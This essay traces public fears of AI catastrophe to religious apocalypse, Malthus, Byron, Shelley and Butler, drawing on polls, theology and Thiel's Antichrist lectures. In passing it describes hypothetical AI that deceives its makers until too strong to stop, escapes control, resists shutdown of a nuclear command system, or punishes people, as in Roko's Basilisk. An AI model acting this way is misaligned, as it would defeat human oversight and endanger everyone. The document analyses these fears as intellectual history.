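# Historical origins of public fears about artificial intelligence and catastrophe

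## What is feared, and how to tell where a fear came from

Seventy-three percent of American adults are very or somewhat concerned that future artificial intelligence (AI) systems could threaten human survival, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026). AI refers to computer systems that do work which otherwise takes human thought, such as writing, planning or recognising a face. People imagined such machines turning on their owners long before anyone could build one. Some of the concern the poll measured may therefore reflect inherited expectations that people held before they met any AI system. It is hard to say how much, because the poll followed public warnings about "rogue" AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, and such news can frighten people even if they don't know the old stories.

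Five older sources come up most often in explanations of the fear: religious apocalypse, Thomas Malthus's argument that population outruns food, Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, the atomic bomb, and the collapse of the natural environment. Each resembles part of the present fear, but such resemblances are easy to find. Testing any of the five first requires knowing which fear needs explaining and what would count as evidence that an older idea shaped it.

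### Four meanings of "AI catastrophe"

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) uses the word "omnicide" for an event that kills all or almost all humans. It sorts such events by whether anyone intended the killing and, if so, whether that was a state, an institution, an individual or the AI itself. The scheme is useful because the hostile machine, which most people picture first, is only one of its categories.

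Loss of human control means that AI systems act in ways that nobody can correct or stop. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reserves the label "strict" for events that cause the greatest harm and cannot be contained, above all extinction, and separates these from more limited losses of control. People could also survive but lose their influence over events. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), an engineering analysis of how control systems fail, lists the "durable disempowerment" of humanity as an outcome distinct from extinction.

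The collapse of society is a separate fear, in which governments, trade and supply fail but people live on. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats it separately from literal extinction. The distinction matters because survivors might rebuild, though they might also fail to. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) pointed out that a fallen civilisation would have to recover without the easily reached coal and oil that its ancestors burned.

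The last of the four is disaster that people cause by using AI, for instance to attack computer networks or to make a biological weapon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts such malicious use in one chapter and loss of control in another, under malfunctions. Many members of the public make the same distinction. When Quinnipiac asked respondents which worried them more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents.

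These meanings overlap. Extinction and collapse are outcomes, while misuse and loss of control are mostly ways of reaching them, so a single event could belong under two headings. The differences still matter for history. A story about a creature that escapes its maker resembles loss of control and has little to do with misuse, whereas the bombing of a city on a government's orders is entirely misuse. Anyone who claims that "the fear of AI" comes from one old source needs to say which fear they mean.

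A poll's wording can also affect how much fear it finds. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll of October 2026 in which 33 percent of Americans saw a "high risk" of human extinction from the growth of AI, and 73 percent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers. The extinction figure is less than half of Quinnipiac's 73 percent, but opinion may not have changed between the two polls, because being concerned that something could happen is a weaker attitude than rating it a high risk.

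### Superintelligence, existential risk and AI safety

A superintelligence is a machine that exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. The usual worry is that its makers would give it the wrong goal and be unable to correct the mistake because it could outwit them. In Bostrom's example, somebody asks such a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it kills that person by turning all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device.

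An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Bostrom graded risks by how many people they affect and how badly, and reserved the term for those that are both global and "terminal". This excludes even a terrible world war if humanity could recover from it, but includes a world government that permanently stopped progress, even if billions of people lived under it.

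That second case causes confusion. According to IEET's *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, "terminal" in Bostrom's sense includes conditions that people endure, while many writers use "existential risk" more narrowly, for threats to the existence of the species. A reader who sees the phrase in a headline will probably take it in the narrow sense, though the researcher who supplied it may have meant the wide one.

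AI safety is the field of research on preventing harm from AI systems. Early organised work in the field focused mainly on catastrophic harm from superintelligence. The field is now much broader, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* has chapters on unreliable systems, jobs and human autonomy as well as loss of control.

### What "shaped" can mean

Saying that an old story shaped a modern fear is a causal claim, but writers on the subject often base it on a comparison of the two. Three kinds of evidence should be kept separate.

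**Structural resemblance** means that two ideas share a pattern. Comparing the two texts is enough to establish a resemblance, but not to show that one idea came from the other. Both may respond to the same facts or descend from a third source, or the idea may be easy to reach independently. The historian Quentin Skinner, in *Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas* (1969), warned against crediting political thinkers with views on the strength of a "chance similarity of terminology". Loose descriptions also make resemblances easy to find. "Something we made harms us" fits AI, but also cars and the national debt. Resemblance is stronger evidence of influence when the ideas share many specific features that the subject itself doesn't force on anyone who writes about it.

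**Documented borrowing** means that an author cites or names an earlier work, or that some record shows the author using it. Researchers can gather this evidence systematically from footnotes, drafts, letters and interviews. *Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science Fiction in HCI Literature* (2018) looked for science fiction in research on human-computer interaction (how people use computers) and found 52 relevant papers, 10 of them on robots, AI and related subjects. The political scientist Charli Carpenter, in *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus*, interviewed leading advocates of a ban on fully autonomous weapons and attended their campaign's events. She did so because scholars of international relations often assert a link between popular culture and policy but rarely look for it in observational data.

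But a citation does not show whether or how the cited work influenced the author. One of the papers in the 2018 survey mentions that devices inserted in the body have featured in science fiction from *Doctor Who* to *The Terminator*. The remark only sets the scene, and the research would have gone ahead without it. Bostrom names Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* as a well-known picture of a stable world government that stops progress. He plainly knew the novel, but the sentence does not show whether it gave him the idea or just a convenient label for it. Nor does the lack of a citation rule out influence, since people absorb a great deal that they never cite.

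Confusion on this point has already muddled the argument about AI. According to *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016), which collects lessons from the dispute over machines that surpass human intelligence, philosophers and scientists have used films to illustrate their ideas. Critics have then attacked the films' plots as if they were the hypotheses, and some have attributed those plots to authors who had carefully distanced themselves from them. In such cases, the critics noticed a resemblance, assumed the idea was borrowed, and mistook the borrowed story for the whole argument.

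**Measured effect** means that a survey or experiment finds that exposure to a story, or belief in it, is associated with a change in attitude. Of the three, only this one bears directly on what the public thinks. It requires data on what individuals watched, read or believed, and on what they feared. A survey alone cannot establish which came first, because people who already distrust machines may seek out films about bad ones. An experiment that randomly assigns people to a story avoids this problem, but it usually tests one brief exposure rather than a lifetime of them.

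An experiment by Carpenter and her colleague Kevin Young shows both the strength and the limits of the method. According to their article in Good Authority, a political science site, they asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which of a list of Hollywood films and series they had seen, several about killer robots. Half answered before giving their views on autonomous weapons, and half answered afterwards. If a reminder of such films frightens people, the first half should have opposed the weapons more. Overall it did not, and the phrase "killer robots" made no difference either. People who had seen a lot of science fiction did oppose the weapons more, and more strongly if the film questions came first, but this held only for the most devoted viewers.

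Carpenter, writing on the blog Duck of Minerva, concluded that campaigners were channelling popular concern, not manufacturing it. She seems to be right about the label. It is harder to tell from this design whether films had shaped opinion over the years, because a reminder may add little for people who have known about murderous robots since childhood, and nearly all American adults have. The weapons in question were also much closer to existing technology than a superintelligence. Pintér (2026), in a Hungarian review of the research on science fiction and AI, reaches the compatible conclusion that science fiction gives people a frame of reference for thinking about AI, but that its effect on their beliefs is indirect and depends heavily on context.

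### From a film to a public fear

In the 1970 film *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, a computer takes command of the American nuclear arsenal and uses it to rule its makers. Suppose that a scientist today warns governments to keep AI out of nuclear command because a system with the power to launch could resist any attempt to shut it down. The warning clearly resembles the film, but the resemblance alone does not show that the film influenced it. Armed forces use computers to help manage nuclear weapons, and that fact could have prompted the film and the warning independently.

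A historian would need a record to show that a scientist's warning borrowed from a film and didn't just resemble it. The scientist might name the film in the warning, or mention in an interview having seen it as a student. The dates would have to fit, so notes that set out the argument before the scientist saw the film would count heavily against the claim. An odd shared detail that the subject does not require would count in favour. Even a signed statement that "I got this from *Colossus*" would not settle whether the film supplied the reasoning or only an image to illustrate it.

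Whether the film or the warning made the public more afraid of AI is a separate question. To answer it, a researcher would have to show that people who saw the film, or who read the warning, came to fear AI more than similar people who did neither. The cleanest test would randomly assign volunteers to watch *Colossus* or an unrelated film, and question them before the showing, just after it and again some months later. The result could easily differ from the historian's, since the scientist might have taken everything from the film but had no newspaper print the warning, or the film might have frightened millions of people without the scientist ever hearing of it.

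If films do have an effect, they could make people more afraid of some catastrophes and less afraid of others. Bostrom suggested in 2002 that people who learn about the future from films and novels will overestimate the likelihood of endings that make a good story, such as a war against robots that human heroes win, and underestimate dull ones, such as a sudden extinction that leaves nobody to tell of it. He offered this "good-story bias" as a supposition. *The Loss of Control Playbook* gives it some support, remarking that extinction-level scenarios are hard to tell as clear stories because so many of their steps are unknown.

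### Popular fear and learned fear

A fear is scholarly if a few writers or scientists have expressed it in print, and popular if a large part of the public holds it. A single well-dated book or paper can establish that a scholarly fear existed. Establishing a popular fear takes polls or, if there are none, some record of what ordinary people read and said.

Academics can raise a fear decades before newspapers do. In 2002 Bostrom listed a badly programmed superintelligence among the ways in which humanity might end, and complained that scholars had published more on the dung fly than on existential risks. Other academics had worried about such machines before him. In The Conversation, a scholar of ancient apocalypses and a scholar of press coverage report collecting every article that used the words "apocalypse" or "apocalyptic" in the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Washington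 Post* from 1980 to 2023. After removing pieces on religion and entertainment, they had 9,380 that mentioned nuclear war, disease, climate change or AI. AI was practically absent through 2015. In 2023, for the first time, more of these articles mentioned AI than nuclear war.

Newspapers are an imperfect gauge of what people feel. The two scholars rely on research that finds the media reflect public opinion more than they direct it, but that research dealt mostly with views on policy. They also excluded entertainment coverage, and with it the film reviews where a machine apocalypse would have appeared in the 1980s. Their count shows that American journalists did not treat AI as something that might really end the world until about a decade ago, although audiences had been paying to see films about it for much longer. Ticket sales are also poor evidence of fear, since people enjoy frightening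 stories without believing them.

So a novel from 1818 or a lecture from 1950 may have helped shape scholars' fears about AI today but had little effect on the public's, or vice versa.

Nearly all of this evidence is Western, and most of it is American. The polls and the newspaper count come from the United States, the films are mostly from Hollywood, and writers on the subject usually have the Jewish and Christian religious tradition in mind. Other cultures have also imagined artificial beings, such as the brass horseman in the *Thousand and One Nights* who turns to show travellers the road. Surveys of Americans cannot show whether such tales play any part in how people in Cairo or Jakarta now feel about AI. Conclusions about where the fear came from therefore hold, at best, for the societies that produced the evidence.

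## Religious apocalypse and the end of the world

The oldest of the five sources is a small group of Jewish and Christian texts about how the present world will end. "Apocalypse" comes from the Greek for an unveiling, and a text counts as one if it reveals God's plan, regardless of any disasters in that plan. In *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity. Then came new religious movement*, the scholar of religion Robert Geraci dates the true apocalypses from the second century BCE to the first century CE, when Greek and then Roman rulers governed the Jews. The prophet Isaiah had promised new heavens and a new earth long before that, but Geraci reads his promise as a metaphor, while the later writers meant it literally.

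### Daniel, 4 Ezra and Revelation

The Book of Daniel took its final form around 165 BCE, while a Greek king was persecuting Jews for practising their religion. Daniel dreams that four beasts, each representing an empire, rise from the sea and that a heavenly court takes away their power. An angel tells him that many of the dead will wake, some to everlasting life and others to everlasting contempt. An unknown Jewish author wrote 4 Ezra around 100 CE, a generation after a Roman army destroyed the Temple in Jerusalem. In it, Ezra asks the angel Uriel why God lets a wicked empire flourish while his own people suffer, and Uriel answers that the present age is old and nearly over. In Revelation, a Christian text from about the same time, a man named John sees plagues, a beast that the nations worship, a last judgement, and a new heaven and a new earth where nobody dies.

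In all three texts, a heavenly messenger shows a seer what is to come. Evil dominates the present world, but God will judge the living and the dead and replace the empires with an everlasting kingdom. The faithful will live there in changed bodies. In Daniel the wise shine like stars, and the apostle Paul, whose letters share much of this outlook, promises bodies that cannot decay.

Geraci mainly emphasizes how the believers felt. They saw good and evil at war and themselves on the losing side. He quotes a line from 1 Enoch, another Jewish apocalypse: "We hoped to be the head and have become the tail." Yet they were fundamentally optimistic, because they expected God to put things right. Geraci therefore objects when people call Hollywood disaster films apocalyptic. He uses the word "eschatological" for such films because they are about the end of the world but leave out the new world that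 made believers look forward to it.

Millenarianism is the expectation that a perfect order will soon sweep away the present one. The name comes from the thousand-year reign of Christ in Revelation, though Thelot (2026) notes in *The AI Apocalypse* that some scholars use "millennialism" for versions in which the change comes peacefully. A Christian can revere Revelation without being a millenarian, for instance by reading it as a book about Roman persecution. The women who gathered in the English town of Bedford from 1919 onwards were millenarians. They believed that the Garden of Eden had stood there, and they bought houses nearby to wait for Jesus. The last of them died in 2012, and their money later funded a research centre, which held a conference on AI and apocalypse in 2018. Millenarians don't have to believe in God, since they can expect a revolution or a machine to bring about the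 new order.

Human extinction lacks nearly everything that made apocalyptic texts consoling. The species disappears, nobody judges it, and no better world follows. One passage in 4 Ezra comes close to describing extinction. After the Messiah has reigned for four hundred years, he and all other people die, and the world returns to the silence that existed before creation. But after seven days the dead rise and the judgement begins.

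### How extinction became thinkable

In *X-Risk* (2020), the historian Thomas Moynihan argues that people could not properly think about human extinction until the eighteenth century. Earlier Europeans imagined floods and fires that killed almost everyone, but they assumed that the universe would never permanently lose anything as valuable as humanity. This assumption came partly from the principle of plenitude, the belief that nature eventually realises every possibility. On this view, a species that vanished would return, or already existed elsewhere. Many educated people also supposed that other planets had inhabitants, so the death of everyone on earth would be a local misfortune. In a dialogue written in 1769, the French philosopher Denis Diderot imagines putting out the sun and relighting it, and he does not rule out that today's plants and animals would reappear.

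Fossils did much to weaken this view. In the 1780s Thomas Jefferson still listed the mammoth among America's living animals because he believed that no species had ever died out. In 1796 the anatomist Georges Cuvier compared mammoth bones with those of living elephants and concluded that they came from a separate species that no longer existed. Geologists were also finding that the earth was far older than the few thousand years scholars had calculated from the Bible. People had been absent for almost all of that time, which suggested that the earth could be without them again.

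The third change in Moynihan's account was moral. If goodness is part of the structure of the universe, creatures who recognise it can expect to be protected. Once philosophers began to treat values as something people bring to the world, nothing outside humanity guaranteed its survival or would preserve what it cared about if it died out. This is how Moynihan distinguishes an apocalypse, which gives history a meaning by finishing it, from extinction, which would end meaning.

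The Stoics taught that fire would consume the world and that the same world would then begin again. The Roman poet Lucretius thought the world would fall apart, but he also believed in countless others. In both accounts, as in the seven days of silence in 4 Ezra, the world that ends has a replacement, so these apparent counterexamples support Moynihan's argument more than they weaken it.

Lord Byron's poem "Darkness" leaves the world "treeless, manless, lifeless", with nothing to replace it. Byron wrote it in the cold summer of 1816, after the 1815 eruption of Mount Tambora, in what is now Indonesia, had dimmed the sun over Europe. An Italian astronomer had also caused alarm by predicting that the sun would go out that July. In the poem, the sun goes out, and people burn palaces, huts and finally whole cities for light, and then starve. The last two survivors of a great city, who are enemies,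 meet beside the embers of an altar, see each other's faces and die of horror. Byron fills the poem with biblical images, but nobody in it judges or rescues anyone, and the holy objects on the altar are only fuel.

Mary Shelley spent the summer of 1816 with Byron and published *The Last Man* ten years later. In the novel, a plague in the late twenty-first century kills everyone except, as far as he can tell, the narrator, who finishes his story in an empty Rome in the year 2100. A preacher in Paris promises his followers that their faith will protect them, but they die of the plague too. Shelley still presents the book as a revelation. Her introduction claims that she pieced it together from leaves she found in the cave of the Sibyl, an ancient prophetess. The French writer Jean-Baptiste Cousin de Grainville had published a novel with the same title in 1805, in which the end of the last couple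 allows the dead to be resurrected. Shelley's novel ends without a resurrection, as the narrator sets out in a boat with his dog.

Both works show that by the 1820s a writer could describe the end of humanity as a physical event with no purpose, but not that the public had begun to fear it. Reviewers disliked *The Last Man*, and it stayed out of print for over a century. Moynihan's history mostly covers philosophers, scientists and poets, so it dates the scholarly idea much better than the popular fear.

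### What Geraci found in books about robots

The argument that apocalyptic religion survives in AI comes mainly from Geraci, whose paper *Apocalyptic AI* (2008) was followed by a book with the same title in 2010. The paper identifies three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: alienation in the present world, desire for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of human beings so that they can live there in purified bodies. Geraci finds all three in popular science books about robotics and AI. His chief examples are Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who made the "Singularity" famous. The Singularity is a supposed point at which machines improve themselves so fast that nobody can predict what comes next.

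In Geraci's reading, the ancient war between good and evil becomes a conflict between mind and body, or software and hardware, and alienation becomes frustration with biology. Moravec complained in *Mind Children* (1988) that people learn slowly and that most of what they learn dies with them. He proposed moving the mind into a machine. He described a robot surgeon that scans the brain layer by layer, copies each layer into a program and discards the original, until the patient wakes up in a new body. Kurzweil wrote in 1999 that immortality would then depend on remembering to make backups. Geraci interprets these new machine bodies as the purified bodies of religious apocalypses.

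The heavenly world also has a counterpart in Moravec's "Mind Fire", in which thinking machines spread outward and turn matter into computation, and in Kurzweil's idea of the universe "waking up". Geraci also finds in Moravec the two stages of Revelation, in which Christ reigns on earth for a thousand years before God destroys the old creation. Moravec expected robots first to do all the work, so that people could live in comfortable retirement, and only later to leave biological life behind.

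Geraci claims that researchers in robotics and AI adopted the perspective of American Christians and merged it with science fiction, but his evidence for this borrowing is mostly resemblance. The list of shared features is fairly long. The two stages are the most striking, because a forecast about computers does not obviously need a pleasant interval before the real end. The other features are easier to reach independently. An engineer can resent dying without having read Revelation, and will naturally think of an engineering solution. Kurzweil plainly chose religious language for the title *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, but that doesn't show where he got the forecast.

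Explaining fear this way is also difficult because Moravec and Kurzweil were hopeful. Moravec thought of the machines that would replace humanity as its children. Their books may still have frightened people. A reader who does not expect to be copied into a computer, or who doubts that the copy would be the same person, will find in Moravec a calm description of how the human race ends.

### The same features and the argument that AI will kill everyone

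Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, made the best-known case for extinction by AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that companies grow AI systems by automatic adjustment instead of designing them piece by piece, so nobody can choose exactly what goals the systems end up with. In their view, a superintelligence made this way would have strange goals and would kill everyone by using the earth's matter and energy to pursue them. The table compares this argument, and Moravec's and Kurzweil's hopes, with the ancient pattern.

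| Feature of the ancient texts | Moravec and Kurzweil | Yudkowsky and Soares |
|---|---|---|
| A heavenly messenger reveals the plan | No: they extend trends in computing | No: they give reasons that a reader can dispute |
| Evil rules the present world | In part: the enemy is the mortal body | No: the present world is worth keeping |
| The old order ends, perhaps soon | Yes | Yes |
| A judge separates the good from the wicked | No | No: everyone dies |
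| A perfect world follows | Yes | No |
| People receive new bodies | Yes | No |
| Nobody can prevent the end | Largely: progress leads there | No: governments could stop it |

Only the vaguest row fits. The mismatch in the prevention row may be the most important, because the book's practical point is a demand. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to agree to halt the development of more capable AI and to monitor the chips it requires. An ancient seer could urge people to repent and so save themselves, but not to prevent the last judgement. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim a seer's knowledge either. Their story about an AI called Sable that escapes and kills everyone is only an illustration, and they compare their position to that of someone playing a strong chess program, who can foresee losing but not the moves.

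Thelot disagrees and finds that the "doomer" story closely follows the millenarian script, which Thelot divides into six stages: a soiled world, a prophecy, a tribulation, a threat to humanity's survival, a rescue and a utopia. In the AI version, the tribulation is job losses and social upheaval, the rescuer is the technologist who works out how to control the machine, and the utopia is an age of abundance. But the last two stages come from people who expect the technology to succeed. Yudkowsky and Soares think no one now knows how to control such a machine, which is why they want the work to stop. Thelot adds the optimists' ending to the pessimists' warnings, and the combined story looks more like Revelation than either group's story does alone.

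Some of the mixing of AI fears with religious apocalypse has a basis in the beliefs of AI safety's founders. Several were transhumanists who hoped a well-made superintelligence would help people overcome ageing and death. They saw paradise as a real possibility, as an alternative to a future in which everyone dies.

Thelot's best comparison is between superintelligence and the Antichrist, the enemy of God who deceives humanity and gathers power before Christ defeats him. A dangerous AI might also pretend to be helpful until it was too strong to stop. This similarity is more specific than the fact that both stories involve the end of the world. But anyone who plans to act against a stronger opponent has a reason to hide the plan, so a writer could imagine a deceptive machine without drawing on scripture. Their motives also differ, since the Antichrist wants people to worship him and Yudkowsky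 and Soares's machine has no particular interest in people.

The extinction argument has much more in common with "Darkness". The sun's death in Byron's poem involves no hatred, and it kills generous and cruel people alike. If Moynihan is right, the tradition of imagining such endings formed as confidence in a divine plan weakened. Thelot thinks the warnings' resemblance to older prophecies makes them less relevant to policy, but showing that the resemblance exists does not settle whether it can discredit them.

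### Hope and dread at close range

The anthropologist Beth Singler studied people who hold such expectations, and presented two cases at the 2018 conference in Bedford. One was a two-day meeting that a student philosophy society organised at a British university. About sixty people, most of them young men, attended the second day. The leader of a transhumanist organisation told the audience they had an urgent duty to abolish suffering through technology, including changes that would make people happier from birth. Others imagined humans escaping death and leaving the earth. When Singler suggested to the organisers that their search for a single ultimate good sounded religious, they firmly denied it. She classed the meeting as a case of existential hope, though she thought distress about the present state of the world underlay it.

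Her other case was LessWrong, an online forum Yudkowsky founded for people who want to reason better. In 2010 a member called Roko argued that a future superintelligence devoted to human welfare might punish people who had known it was possible but had not helped build it, because their inaction would have delayed the end of suffering. It could punish them even after they died by creating and tormenting digital copies of them. The idea became known as Roko's Basilisk, after the mythical creature whose glance kills, because hearing the argument supposedly put a person in danger. Yudkowsky banned discussion of it and wrote that it had psychologically harmed some readers. Several members said they had heard the same threat in Sunday school as children.

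Roko's Basilisk fits the ancient pattern of religious apocalypse far better than the argument that AI could cause human extinction. It has a judge who knows what each person did, something like a resurrection, and endless punishment. These elements seem to appear along with the idea of copying minds, without which nobody could punish the dead.

In a 2016 survey of the forum, 84 percent of those who answered the question on religion held no religious views, but only about 30 percent came from families without any. Many members may therefore have grown up with ideas of hell and judgement, and could plausibly have absorbed the old pattern that way. Singler offers a broader explanation. She adapts the anthropologist Mary Douglas's account of dirt as matter out of place, proposing that AI disturbs people because it is mind out of place. She found some of the same unease on Twitter in 2018, when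 a video of a robot jumping over obstacles drew jokes about the *Terminator* films and a demand to kill the robot at once.

Neither case represents the public. The students and forum members had chosen to spend their free time on the future of intelligence, and Singler examined the form anxiety takes but did not try to count how many people feel it.

### The Antichrist in San Francisco and in church

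Religious language about AI has become common among the people who build and finance it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has called his company's technology "magic intelligence in the sky", according to National Catholic Reporter's *How Silicon Valley is using religious language to talk about AI*. The investor Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, went much further in September 2025, when he gave four private lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco. The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel says Antichrist ‘Wants a Nobel Peace Prize.’* reports that transcripts of the lectures were checked against the audio, and that Reuters, the *Guardian* and the *Washington Post* had also obtained transcripts.

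Many Christians who connect AI with the Antichrist expect him to use the technology, but Peter Thiel expects him to suppress it. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) quotes Thiel as saying that in this century "the Antichrist is a Luddite who wants to stop all science". Thiel counts Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and the climate activist Greta Thunberg among the Antichrist's "legionnaires" because, he says, they want a world government that would hold science back. Gizmodo points out that Thiel had earlier helped to fund Yudkowsky.

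Thiel bases his reasoning on a few Bible verses. Paul warns in his first letter to the Thessalonians that destruction will come when people are saying "peace and safety", and Thiel takes the phrase as the Antichrist's slogan. He concludes from the Gospel of Matthew that the Antichrist will win power by talking constantly about Armageddon, the final battle, which will frighten people into accepting a single global state. Thiel had described the same choice, between Armageddon and one-world government, in an interview that the Hoover Institution recorded in October 2024. By July 2026 he had also published two essays on the subject with Sam Wolfe in the magazine *First Things*. They draw on a 1900 story by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov, in which the Antichrist is a charming humanitarian who brings peace.

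In Peter Thiel's account, the fear of AI catastrophe has itself become a sign of the end of the world. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, remarks that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate his businesses. Thiel had opposed regulation on political and economic grounds for decades before he made the argument in biblical terms. Lichtenberg does not think Thiel is insincere, and sincerity is hard to judge from outside, but the order of events suggests that in this instance the theology justified a position he already held.

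David Gibson, who directs a centre on religion and culture at Fordham University, thinks Peter Thiel is plainly wrong to claim that nobody else talks about the Antichrist. In RELEVANT's *Peter Thiel Has Spent Three Years Lecturing on the Antichrist*, Gibson describes Thiel's view as "fairly standard-issue" American evangelicalism, despite its Greek and footnotes. American preachers have also been talking about the Antichrist. Correio Braziliense's *Por que algumas pessoas acreditam que a IA é um Anticristo* (2026) reports that Philip Anthony Mitchell, an influential pastor in Atlanta, had given AI a central role in the end times more than a year earlier. Greg Laurie, who leads a very large church, thinks such a role is quite possible, and a third pastor, Mike Signorelli, has linked AI to the Antichrist's arrival.

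Some believers identify AI with the second beast of Revelation, which leads people to worship the first. Some details in the text seem to fit AI, such as an image that comes to life and speaks, and a mark needed to buy or sell. But readers can apply these details to many different things. According to Mint's *AI has a god problem*, Joseph Hutchinson, a Baptist pastor in South Carolina, told his congregation that AI surveillance would be powerful in the events of Revelation. Thiel has applied the verse about the mark to tax enforcement and international bank transfers.

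The Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet's version of the report on the pastors includes a historical comparison by Jeffrey Pugh, a professor at Elon University in North Carolina. Pugh's grandmother believed that President Franklin Roosevelt was the Antichrist. During the Cold War it was the Soviet Union, and after the attacks of 11 September 2001 some Christians said it was Islam. If each generation fits its current enemy into an existing prophecy, then in many cases the fear of AI probably comes first and the religious interpretation follows. Hutchinson has noticed something similar. He told the *Wall Street Journal* columnist whose article Mint carried that the more people outside the church predict doom, the more his listeners conclude that the preacher and the Bible were right.

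A 2022 Pew Research Center survey, cited by Cumhuriyet, found that about 40 percent of American adults, and 47 percent of Christians, believed they were living in the end times. Pew conducted the survey in the spring, before the release of ChatGPT that November, so the current alarm about AI cannot have produced the belief. The belief also cannot account for all of the alarm. Quinnipiac found in 2026 that 73 percent of adults were concerned about AI and human survival. If 40 percent still hold the end-times belief, at least 33 percent have the concern without the belief. Determining whether believers fear AI more than other people do requires studies that ask the same individuals about both, as Matthew Billet and colleagues have done with beliefs about the end of the world.

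Christians who share these texts also disagree about what to do. John Lennox, a mathematician and Christian writer, finds that some predictions of an AI takeover "scarily parallel" biblical prophecy, according to Evangelicals Now's *AI ‘scarily parallels Biblical prophecy’* (2025). He thinks people who take the scientists' warnings seriously should take the Bible's seriously too. N. T. Wright, a leading New Testament scholar, sees serious dangers in AI but regards speculation about the Antichrist as "very American", according to The Christian Post's *NT Wright warns of AI dangers* (2026). Pope Leo XIV compared the pursuit of AI to the Tower of Babel in a May 2026 encyclical. He favours regulation, for which Thiel has accused him of unwittingly serving the Antichrist.

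Hutchinson expects AI to play a part in the events of Revelation, but he agrees with President Trump that America should not slow down and let China get ahead. He also hopes AI will find cures for diseases. He believes he is ready for the rapture, when Christ will take the faithful out of the world, so he says that what he sees coming "doesn't scare me", though he worries about people who aren't ready.

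## Malthus, scarcity and being outcompeted

In *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798), the English clergyman Thomas Malthus argued that people multiply faster than their food supply, so scarcity keeps killing the surplus. The disaster he described is continual, with no divine judge and no final day. Later writers extended his argument to animals and then to machines. Applied to machines, it becomes a fear that they will multiply, compete with people for what both need, and win.

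### The argument of 1798

Malthus began by assuming that people need food and that the "passion between the sexes" will stay about as strong as it is. He argued that an unchecked population grows geometrically, multiplying by the same factor in every period, while food grows arithmetically, because farmers can add only the same fixed amount each time. He took his rate of population growth from the United States, where land was plentiful and the population had doubled in 25 years. For food, he guessed that Britain could increase its harvest every 25 years by as much as it produced in 1798, which he considered a generous estimate.

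Malthus put Britain's population at 7 million. After *n* periods of 25 years it would reach 7 × 2ⁿ million, while the food supply would support 7 × (1 + *n*) million.

| Years from the start | Population if nothing checks it | People the food can support |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 million | 7 million |
| 25 | 14 million | 14 million |
| 50 | 28 million | 21 million |
| 75 | 56 million | 28 million |
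| 100 | 112 million | 35 million |

Malthus argued that fewer births or more deaths must constantly hold the population down to what the food supply can support, so he did not expect Britain ever to contain 77 million people with nothing to eat. He called these checks on population misery and vice, and in 1803 he added a gentler one, late marriage. If wages rose, the poor would have more surviving children, and the extra workers would bring wages down again. His theory therefore describes a constant pressure that keeps most people near subsistence, although many people now use his name for a sudden crash.

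The essay attacked the hopes of William Godwin, a radical philosopher and later the father of Mary Shelley. Godwin had argued in 1793 that reason could improve people until they needed no government, and that they might eventually stop having children and live indefinitely. Malthus replied that people had made no progress towards giving up sex in several thousand years. He also calculated that even if Godwin's society without war or private property came about, hunger would bring back theft, violence and class divisions within about fifty years.

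Both of Malthus's ratios failed. In 1821 a writer called Piercy Ravenstone, whom Thomas Hodgskin quoted in *Popular Political Economy* (1827), objected that knowledge "converts the barren soil into a garden", so nobody could assume that harvests grew by a fixed amount. Britain's population rose from about 10.5 million at its first census in 1801 to about 37 million a century later, yet people generally ate better, partly because Britain sold manufactured goods to pay for imported grain. The birth rate also fell, from an average of nearly five children per woman in the 1870s to about two in the 1930s. Parents had fewer children as they grew richer, which is the opposite of what Malthus's mechanism requires. Godwin, in a late reply to Malthus's essay, had been more hopeful about people's ability to limit their numbers, and events favoured him on this point.

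### Darwin's debt and Butler's machines

The argument survived in biology. Charles Darwin read Malthus in 1838 and later credited him with the idea of a struggle for existence, in *On the Origin of Species* (1859) and in his autobiography. More animals are born than can survive, and those with useful differences leave more offspring. Darwin also saw that the argument is stronger for animals than for people, because animals cannot grow more food or choose to delay breeding.

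In 1860, the year after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, the American botanist Asa Gray explained natural selection by comparing it to the way people improve boats, and remarked that boats would pass on their variations "if boats could engender". *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of early ideas about self-reproducing machines, suggests that this was the first published comparison between biological evolution and technology. Gray meant it only as an illustration, but Samuel Butler, a young Englishman farming sheep in New Zealand, took the comparison much further.

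Butler's letter *Darwin Among the Machines* appeared in *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, on 13 June 1863, under the name Cellarius. Butler observed that machines had developed from the lever to the steamships of his day far faster than any animal had evolved. He wrote that people kept giving machines more power to regulate themselves, and that this power would serve machines as intellect had served humans. "We are ourselves creating our own successors", he wrote, and in time people would be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. The machines would probably treat people well, because they would still need people to feed, repair and build them. Butler nevertheless ended by calling for the immediate destruction of every machine. He added that if readers thought this impossible, that proved their slavery had already begun.

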